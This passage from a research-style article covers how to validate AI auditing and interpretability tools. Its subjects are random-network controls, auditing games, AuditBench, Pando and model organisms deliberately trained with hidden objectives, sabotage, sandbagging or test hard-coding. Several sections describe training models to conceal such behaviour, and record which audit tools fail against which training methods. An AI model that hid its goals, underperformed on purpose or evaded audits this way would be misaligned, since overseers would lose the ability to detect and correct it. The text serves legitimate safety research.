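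p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the real network is no different from the random ones, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks. This is about 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

The paper applied this to BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than the random versions only at the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% by the last layer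 when the embeddings were passed through random layers. The trained model did slightly better than the random versions, and by the final layers the difference was far larger than chance would produce. The claim that the model has learned where places are is therefore partly a claim about its embeddings, and the comparison with random versions shows how much the later layers add.

The more general proposal is to think of an explanation as a simplified model that stands in for the network on a chosen set of questions. The researcher states which questions matter (a distribution μ), which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error (a function D). The quality of an explanation e is its average error,

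L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the best explanation has the lowest L. If even the lowest value is high, none of the allowed explanations is adequate. If several explanations tie for the lowest value, the data can't determine which is right, and the problem is called non-identifiable. A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would at least be able to see the choice.

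### Two explanations that fit the same data

The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny network, which is easy to put in terms of an audit. Let X be 1 if a prompt contains a secret phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the model misbehaves (Y = 1) if at least one of them is on:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

An auditor switches off component B, sees that the misbehaviour still follows a trigger phrase, and concludes that component A is the mechanism. A colleague switches off A, sees the same result, and concludes that the mechanism is B. Both explanations correctly predict the model's behaviour on every prompt, so testing more prompts won't help the auditors choose between them. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because each involves one component.

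The auditor can distinguish these explanations by forcing A and B on separately when the phrase is absent. Forcing on either one makes the model misbehave, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only the other. Only the explanation that includes both components fits these results. A developer who believed the first auditor and removed only A would still have a model that misbehaves.

A random-weights control would not reveal either auditor's mistake, because a random network would be very unlikely to contain either mechanism. The remedy was easy only because the network was small enough that it was clear what to force on. In a large model, backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and finding the experiments that separate them is an open problem.

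### What a failed control shows

One objection to these controls is that a random network's activations can still contain structure from its input. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz for some matrix D. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces WDz, which mixes the same features along different directions. An SAE that finds those features has found real structure, but that structure comes from the text rather than from training. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility. In their toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser, even when the input was plain noise, so some of the structure may come from the architecture. They leave open which effect explains their main result.

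I think the objection is right, and it limits what a failed control can show. If a tool gives the same reading on a random network, that reading can't by itself support the claim that the model learned or computes the thing in question. The information may still be present in the trained model, and the tool may still be useful. A probe that detects prompts about explosives might work just as well on a random network and still make a decent filter, but it would be poor evidence that the model has learned to recognize dangerous prompts. A program that reads only the text might do as well as the probe, which is worth testing separately.

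Passing is also limited evidence, because a tool that never flags anything passes every negative control. A random network is an easy test for a deception detector because it can't hold a conversation. By the zero-miss formula from the previous section, no false alarms on 100 random networks would put the false-alarm rate below about 3%, but only for random networks. A model trained similarly but without the planted behaviour is a harder control, though it is only as good as the evidence that the behaviour is absent.

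These controls also do not measure stability. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that rarely active components in their widest SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active only 58.5% of the time after a paraphrase.

### Running the control

The validator should choose a control that removes what the claim is about while preserving as much else as possible. For the claim "the later layers compute location", the control is a model with random layers and trained embeddings. For "this model has a hidden goal", it is a similar model without one. The control must go through the whole procedure, including any retraining of the tool and any search for the best settings. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes little compute, but retraining can take a lot. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of the largest Pythia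 model.

Before looking at the real result, the validator should write down the score, the layers to test, the number of control runs and the threshold. The threshold should include a minimum difference as well as a p-value, because if the random networks barely differ from one another, even a trivial improvement will be statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using several seeds and judging each measure separately, since a tool can beat its baselines on one measure but not another.

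The validator has to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, so for 12 layers and an overall threshold of 5%, each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.0042. A hundred random networks can't produce a value below 0.0099, so no layer could pass, however good its score. The validator would need at least 239 random networks. Another method needs fewer: record only the best layer's score for each random network and compare the real network's best score with those. If it beats all 100, p is 0.0099 for the whole search, and the number of layers needs no further correction.

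## Testing tools on models with known hidden behaviours

Negative controls measure a tool's false alarms, but measuring its misses requires models that definitely have the property it is meant to detect. The most direct way to get one is to build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. In an auditing game, one group builds a model organism and another group tries to find the behaviour without knowing what it is.

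Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025, and three of their four teams found the hidden objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even where those scores conflict with what people want. They taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all fictional, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to conceal its objective when asked about it.

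Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth had only API access, which let it send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. This is limited evidence that auditors need to see inside the model, because only one team worked without that access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The successful teams had both the weights and training data, so their success can't show which of the two mattered. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

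### Building the model organism

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a two-stage method for implanting the objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained the model on documents about the biases. Then they had it write several answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer catered to, and trained it to prefer the answers with the highest counts to those with the lowest.

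The builders then have to confirm that the behaviour is present. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues kept five biases out of the second stage of training, so the model had read about them but never practised exploiting them. After training, it exploited these biases more often too. This suggests that it had learned a fairly general aim of pleasing reward models, because memorised habits would not extend to biases it had not practised. When they trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers instead, the behaviour generalised less well. Such a model might pass a check on its practised habits without having a general objective to find.

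The third step is to train the model not to admit the behaviour. Before this step, when a user asked the Llama model about one of its odd habits, it would say that reward models favoured the habit. A game with that model would mostly test whether anyone thought to ask. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had Claude devise conversations that might get the model to reveal its objective. They collected answers that revealed the objective and answers that hid it, then trained the model to prefer the latter. Afterwards, similar questions almost never got the model to admit the objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

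The details of this step can change which tools seem to work. Marks and colleagues had some success with two indirect methods on the original model. Making the model write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. On the Llama version, both methods worked before the concealment training and almost never afterwards. A validator who tested the third-person method on only one of these models could have concluded that it works or that it doesn't, depending on the model, even though both had the same planted objective.

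### Blinding the investigators and scoring their answers

Investigators who know the answer will look in the right place, so the builders have to keep it from them. This makes human games hard to repeat, since a team that has learned the answer can't play again and skilled auditors are scarce. An AI agent can start from the same state any number of times. In Anthropic's replay of the 2025 game, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing them.

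Investigators also shouldn't know whether there is anything to find. If every model in the game has a hidden behaviour, an investigator who always suspects one will be right every time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) therefore mixed three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic with two benign ones. An auditing agent called Petri held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to judge the five models from the results. He classified all five correctly, which coin flips would do one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. But the test skipped the concealment step, so the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

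Investigators did much worse in a similar game. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* describes five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. Using black-box methods and deception probes, the blinded team classified one of the five correctly. Once it could also train the models further, it classified two correctly, while coin flips would average 2.5. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate in either game, but the contrast suggests that a method that catches open sabotage may not catch concealed underperformance.

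The last step is to compare the investigators' conclusions with the known answer under a rule fixed in advance. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which tests a method for making hidden biases easier to find, counts an investigation as successful only if the final report names the specific preference, such as a preference for owls. Without such a rule, an investigator could score well with vague accusations such as "the model seems biased". The result also depends on the number of guesses and on the grader, which can make errors in applying the rule.

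### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model organism can't show how its performance depends on the behaviour or on how researchers planted it. AuditBench varies both. Its 14 behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

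Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained one model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document finetuning, they trained another on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations that had found the behaviour in the model itself, under the name PRISM-4.

They also used two kinds of training against confession. Both use conversations in which the model confessed, along with versions rewritten to remove the confession. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the project, before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on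 transcripts confessed on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%. Combining the two ways of implanting a behaviour with the two ways of training against confession gives four models per behaviour.

AuditBench checked that the behaviours were present by testing each model in 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than ordinary Llama did. This is a fairly low bar, because a behaviour can become more common and still be rare. The 6 AuditBench models that failed the stricter check in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* were based on Qwen3-14B, not Llama, so those failures don't transfer directly to the main AuditBench results. Still, when a tool misses a behaviour that a model seldom shows, the problem may lie with the model organism rather than the tool.

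The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it had to submit ten predictions. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one prediction captured the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration, or 11,648 in total. The table gives overall success rates for nine of the configurations.

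| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only (default agent) | Sends messages and sets the model's instructions | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Supplies the first words of the answer, has the model write the user's message, or has it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | A second model writes many varied prompts for the method | 51.6% |
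| Scaffolded user sampling | The same | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The same | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Provides summaries and transcripts of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the model's activations in a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers | 22.3% |

The other four tools were white-box. An activation verbalizer and a second kind of steering each beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This kind of steering pushes activations towards those that follow a confession-seeking opening. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

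The overall rates average over large differences between training methods. Across all tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% on models trained with documents and SFT, but only 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since the four groups are the same size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. The gap makes sense because a model that has learned its behaviour from documents can easily be made to write another such document.

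On the models trained with transcripts and KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and SFT, the easiest group, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on KTO models. If Sheshadri and colleagues had built only the easiest group, white-box tools would have looked helpful.

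Some of the drop from SFT to KTO may be due to tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 models covering six of the behaviours, all trained with SFT and none with KTO. The published results for two of those behaviours, animal welfare and deferring to users, cover all 64 runs per configuration, so they include models used for tuning. A validator could avoid this problem by tuning on some behaviours and reporting results only for the rest.

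### Why a useful tool may not help an investigator

Petri's transcripts contain evidence of hidden behaviours, but an agent that could read them did slightly worse than one that could only chat. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of result a tool-to-agent gap. They also tested each tool on fixed prompts without the agent. In one version of this test, a language model that had been told the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to improve the agent's success rate. An auditor has to work out what the hidden behaviour is, which is harder than recognising evidence for a known one.

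One of the three causes Sheshadri and colleagues give is that agents often don't use a good tool enough. The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With the plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours in document-trained models that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helps because it generates varied prompts that the agent doesn't think to write.

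A noisy tool can also lead an agent away from a method that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent did. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. Petri's standard instructions concentrate on opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with most of the planted behaviours. The transcripts did help the agent detect deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60. Honesty steering distracted the agent in a different way, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them.

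The third cause is that an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An SAE found components related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the behaviour. Petri's summaries of another model directly described its enthusiasm growing over a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

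The same thing happened in the sabotage game. Petri's scores and summaries for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but its overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the incriminating conversations got lost among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found the other two by reading the conversations that Petri had scored highest.

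A tool may therefore be useful even if it does poorly with one agent, and a good result on fixed prompts doesn't show that it will help an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Anyone planning to use a tool with a different agent or with human auditors would have to repeat the comparison.

### When asking would have been enough

In one AuditBench case, a white-box tool, an SAE, did better than weak questioning but worse than stronger questioning. The model under test was the document-trained model with SFT that was sceptical of AI regulation. The default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, which pointed it towards AI governance, it succeeded in 8. With scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which looks inside the model, it succeeded in 15.

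*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. If prompting alone could have recovered the answer, an improvement after adding a white-box tool doesn't show that the tool provided information available only inside the model. Their benchmark controls how much the model reveals about itself, so they can measure what a white-box tool adds in each case.

Each Pando model answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about it. The researchers drew a random decision rule that depends on one to four of the facts, for example "yes if the car is new and has more than 300 horsepower", and trained the rule into the small model Gemma-2-2B. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test cases. They then varied the explanations:

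- Some models learned to give the true reason for each decision.
- Others learned to give a confident false reason, based on facts that the rule doesn't use.
- The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

There are 720 models, 20 for each combination of three subjects (cars, films and policy violations), four rule sizes and three kinds of explanation. For each model, an AI agent is given ten inputs with the model's answers, and sometimes the output of one tool on those same inputs. One language model writes down a guess at the rule, and a second applies that rule to 90 new inputs. Accuracy is the share of new inputs on which the prediction matches the audited model's answer. Every method gets the same ten examples, so an auditor with a white-box tool can't score higher merely by querying the model more.

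Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let D be the examples seen so far, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let A(D, V) be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses D, V and X, and A(D, V, W) the accuracy of the best one that also uses W. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

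The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing W reduces uncertainty about Y when D, V and X are already known. If the explanation contains the whole rule, this term is zero and even a perfect white-box tool can't improve on the best predictor.

The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right side, suppose that someone without W puts the chance of "yes" at q, and that learning W changes it to q′. The best guess is right with probability ½ + |q − ½| without W and ½ + |q′ − ½| with it, so accuracy can't improve by more than |q′ − q|. Pinsker's inequality limits |q′ − q| to at most the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

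The limit is loose, since a gain of 5 percentage points requires only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, while an evenly balanced yes/no answer contains 0.69. The formula also compares the best possible predictors, but a real agent may not use all the information in the examples. A tool could then help the agent by presenting that information more clearly, or hurt it by being distracting, neither of which is possible with an ideal predictor.

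The table shows average accuracy in percent. Gradient methods measure how strongly the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" scores responds to each part of the input. Relevance patching is a refined version of this. To get an explanation, the researchers start the reply with the model's actual answer followed by "because" and let the model continue.

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
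|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked better than any white-box tool when the explanations were true. When they were false or absent, gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues say those other tools stayed within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the model's computation, fell 2.3 points below it when the explanations were true.

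The gradient methods probably helped because their scores depend on what the model does with each fact. Zhong and colleagues analysed what explained the importance each tool assigned to facts in the car models. For relevance patching, whether the rule used a fact explained 55.5% of the variance, beyond what the fact's name and value explained. For the logit lens, it explained only 2.3%, while which fact it was explained 46.8%. The logit lens could show that the model had represented the car's brand, but gave little indication of whether the brand affected the decision.

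To work out the whole rule, the agent needs the exact thresholds as well as the right facts. When there were no explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy by only 4.7 points, although it added 16.8 points to a combined measure of how many relevant facts the agent found and how many irrelevant ones it avoided. For rules with four facts, every method's accuracy was between 57% and 61%.

Even the advantage of gradient methods depends on the baseline. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that considers many possible decision trees and takes a vote among those that fit the ten examples. Without access to the model's internals, it reached 77.1% with no explanations, 76.3% with true ones and 78.5% with false ones. These scores are about as good as those of plain gradients, and the last nearly matches relevance patching. So part of the gain from white-box tools seems to come from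 the language model's failure to use all the information in the examples. The program did have an unfair advantage, because it assumed that the rule was a decision tree, and an auditor wouldn't normally know that. Still, its results show that a validator needs a strong black-box baseline as well as an equal number of questions.

Zhong and colleagues also let an AI research agent try 78 variants over about 25 hours. It beat relevance patching by only one or two points and found no new source of information. The small model and labelled facts make Pando easier than most real audits, but its agents couldn't choose their own questions, as auditors usually can. The results are decent evidence against assuming that white-box access helps by itself, but they don't show that better white-box tools would fail, or that white-box access wouldn't help investigators who can follow up on what they see.

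### What a good score establishes

A good score shows that a particular combination of tool and user detected certain behaviours under certain conditions. In AuditBench's best result, Claude Haiku 4.5, using scaffolded text completion and allowed ten guesses, identified one of 14 planted behaviours in 86.6% of runs. The runs used Llama models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had supervised fine-tuning against confessing it. Shortening this to "the tool detects hidden behaviours 87% of the time" omits conditions that affect the rate. Changing only how the behaviour is implanted cuts the rate to roughly a third.

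The score also measures only sensitivity. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten predictions, so AuditBench can't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. Nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so a "wrong" guess may describe something real. To estimate specificity, a validator would have to add clean models, as Treutlein and colleagues did, and let the agent answer that a model has no hidden behaviour.

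These conditions matter most when an audit finds nothing. In VentureBeat's account, Marks hopes developers will be able to give a new model to people who are very good at finding hidden goals and take some assurance from their failure. The strength of that assurance depends on the detection rate. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden behaviour, and it adapts the AuditBench agent so that the agent can report "nothing found" and never accuses a clean model. At the 86.6% detection rate, a "nothing found" report would lower the chance to about 3%. At the roughly 31% rate for transcript-trained models, the same report would lower the chance only to about 15%. Which figure is closer depends on which kind of model organism, if either, the company's model resembles.

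## Whether results on planted behaviours carry over to real models

Validators test tools on model organisms in the hope that a tool that finds behaviours researchers planted would also find behaviours that arose by accident in ordinary training. This follows only if planted and natural behaviours are alike in the ways that affect the tool. *on model organisms 1*, a post from June 2026, distinguishes between studying an altered model to show what the alteration does and studying it to learn about other models that share a property. A researcher can show that training on cake recipes changes a model's activations whatever other models are like, but to claim that a tool would find a hidden goal in a commercial model, they need the organism to resemble that model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes similar questions in biology about how an organism represents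 other systems and what justifies choosing it.

For the inference to hold, planted and natural cases have to be similar in at least these respects:

- how the model represents the behaviour internally, including any side effects of the training that produced it
- how often the behaviour appears, and in what situations
- how well the model conceals it
- the condition of the rest of the model, such as its knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation
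- the model's size and design
- what the auditor has to work with, especially a copy of the model from before it acquired the behaviour

Nobody can check the whole list directly, because that would require a collection of natural hidden behaviours with known answers. But researchers can change one item, hold the others roughly fixed, and see whether the tool's readings change. If the readings change, a result from one version of that item may not hold for another.

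### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Most organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on data that all concern one topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this leaves a trace in the model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the topic. They gave the original model and the fine-tuned one the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At a middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they calculated

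δ = average over passages of (fine-tuned model's activation − original model's activation)

They turned δ into words with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. They also added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When they added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

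Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 organisms had learned. With the readings and five questions, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. Without the readings, the best agent managed 39% with 50 questions. In a smaller test, the trace remained readable when they compared the organism with a version from before its chat training, so an auditor wouldn't need the exact model the builders started from.

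The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. Three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, while the result for the third was unclear. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A tool can therefore do well on narrow organisms by detecting a constant bias towards one topic, which a behaviour from ordinary training may not produce.

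Some organisms also state their hidden behaviour in the text they generate. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, examined Qwen versions of AuditBench's document-trained models. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned the fictional assistant or its fictional maker from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those stated the hidden behaviour as fact. An auditor who collected 100 completions could therefore expect about three to state the behaviour unprompted. Similar leaks may help explain why text completion did so well on AuditBench's document-trained Llama models.

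Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. When they added as much unrelated text as original training text, their agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the planted facts. But the models, most noticeably one Llama model, also learned those facts less well, which may partly explain why the agent did worse.

### One behaviour, seven training methods

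Training methods are hard to compare when the resulting models differ in how often they show the planted behaviour. Suppose a tool finds a behaviour in 60% of the models that learned it from documents and 30% of those that learned it from conversation transcripts. If the document-trained models also show the behaviour twice as often, the training method itself may have had no effect on the tool's success rate. AuditBench's large gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models could have the same explanation, because its builders didn't match how often the models showed their behaviours.

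Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did match them in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. Six of their seven methods train a finished model further, using conversations, documents or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Each of these three kinds of training was done with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into the data. With some repeats, the seven methods produced 61 organisms. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled variants, or students, by training a clean model of the other family on answers from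 a model that had the quirk.

The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often on prompts that should trigger it. On new prompts of this kind, nearly all the directly trained versions showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On prompts that should not trigger them, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average. The researchers also had a language model read ordinary samples from each trained model, and they left a group of submarine models out of the main results because the quirk was too easy to guess from the samples.

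One of their tools, an activation verbalizer, described the difference between the organism's activations and the original model's. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk from these descriptions.

| Organisms | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained organisms | 28.9% |
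| Students of document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained organisms | 5.6% |

For almost every quirk and base model, integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest results with the verbalizer and with steering, but not always with the logit lens. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The source of the training data also affected the results. Changing only the order of the data made little difference in the cake models, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the spread in results.

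In eight comparisons with the verbalizer, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find twice, made it easier to find twice, and left it about the same four times. It was therefore a less dependable remedy than the earlier work suggested. Minder and colleagues may still be right about their own models, since they let the strength of the behaviour fall and didn't use the verbalizer.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are hard to read because they learn the quirk from another model's normal style of answer instead of from unnatural training data. This is plausible but untested. Being harder to read also doesn't necessarily make students more realistic. The study's main weakness is scale. The models have about a billion parameters, the quirks are harmless, and the integrated method changes only one stage of training. The study is still strong evidence that a score from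 one training method can't substitute for scores from the others, even when the behaviour is equally frequent.

### Damaged organisms

Planting a behaviour can also harm the rest of the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) proposes three criteria for a valid model organism. The behaviour must appear when its trigger is present and rarely otherwise. The model must keep its general ability, measured with MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Its written reasoning and activations must also look natural.

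To measure how natural the organism's reasoning is, a language model judge reads solutions to maths problems and decides whether the organism or its base model wrote them. If the judge is right a share d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, so a judge that performs at chance (d = 0.5) gives a perfect score. For activations, the score is 1 minus the share of words decoded from δ that relate to the planted behaviour.

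Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 of the Pando organisms, the small models with planted decision rules. The judge recognised the organisms' reasoning about 77% of the time, for a score of 0.47, and their conversation scores averaged 85.7% of the base model's. They then retrained all 80 with DPO, using the same rules and requiring the same 95% accuracy. The judge's success rate fell to between 53% and 58%, and the conversation scores regained much of what they had lost. The rules can therefore be planted with less damage than the original training caused.

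The damage was also correlated with changes in what the tools found. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in the four validation scores explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the decision rule explained.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 of the OLMo organisms from the *Lottery*, but only when the logit lens was applied to the organism alone. In that case, the rank correlation between general knowledge and the lens's success was 0.76 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.92). The correlation was 0.16 when the lens was applied to the difference from the base model, and slightly negative for the activation verbalizer. The 0.76 also mostly reflects a difference between nine DPO organisms and ten that learned by imitation. The DPO group had both better general knowledge and more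 readable activations, and something else about DPO could have caused both.

A check on the original Pando organisms shows that such a correlation can mislead. Tools did better on the more capable organisms, but so did an agent with no tool. That agent saw only ten answers, all correct under the planted rule, so the organism's general ability couldn't have helped it. Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to the rules, since a simpler rule is easier to guess and damages a model less when researchers train it in. Comparing each organism with its own retrained version removes much of this problem. In that comparison, the performance of the agent with no tool showed no link to the organism's ability, which makes the logit-lens result more credible.

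Damage can raise or lower a tool's score. A trace of the training topic makes detection too easy, while a loss of general ability may make the logit lens less informative. Damage can also weaken the black-box baseline. One released Pando organism gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, so a white-box tool would look better against the baseline on that model than on one that could explain its decisions.

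Wang and colleagues' own results are also mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical questions, they planted biases towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. They audited 163 versions of the model with tools that included the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. Readings for the race bias were more relevant in organisms with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but readings for the gender bias were less relevant in organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40).

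When the planted behaviour is sandbagging, a model organism that has lost a skill looks much like one that is hiding it, but an audit tool can't recover knowledge that is no longer there. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) therefore checks whether its organisms can still accurately describe the hard software vulnerabilities they pretend to miss. None fully passed, partly because even the base model couldn't find these vulnerabilities reliably and partly because the grader was strict.

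Arcadia Alignment found that most existing model organisms had less consistent preferences than their base models, and that one Qwen model from AuditBench used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. An AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and had based its core results on Llama. Another reader argued that small losses on standard tests are expected in models trained to be poetic or flattering. These replies weaken the claim that the organisms are generally damaged, but they don't explain the leaked training documents.

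### Repairing an organism by merging

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over training by imitation, and then merging the organism with its base model. Merging takes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

merged weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × organism weights

The merged model is the organism at q = 1 and the base model at q = 0. For one organism with the age bias, the bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, while the validation scores moved closer to the base model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare. Merging gave the best combined validation score for all three biases, but the gains over DPO alone were small, for example from 0.958 to 0.970 for age.

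They advise against routinely mixing in chat data. In all six of their comparisons, mixing made the written reasoning less natural because the models picked up the chat data's formatting. The activations of the medical organisms were already close to natural, so mixing could improve them very little. A builder whose organisms show a strong trace could still try it, but would need to check both the trace and the reasoning afterwards.

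### Choosing organisms and reporting results

A validator could combine these findings into the following procedure:

1. State which models the claim covers, and whether auditors will have an earlier version of the model for comparison. Test the tool under the same conditions.
2. Plant each behaviour by several methods and in more than one base model. Include conversations, documents, DPO and students of DPO-trained organisms, and add integrated training where the original data are available.
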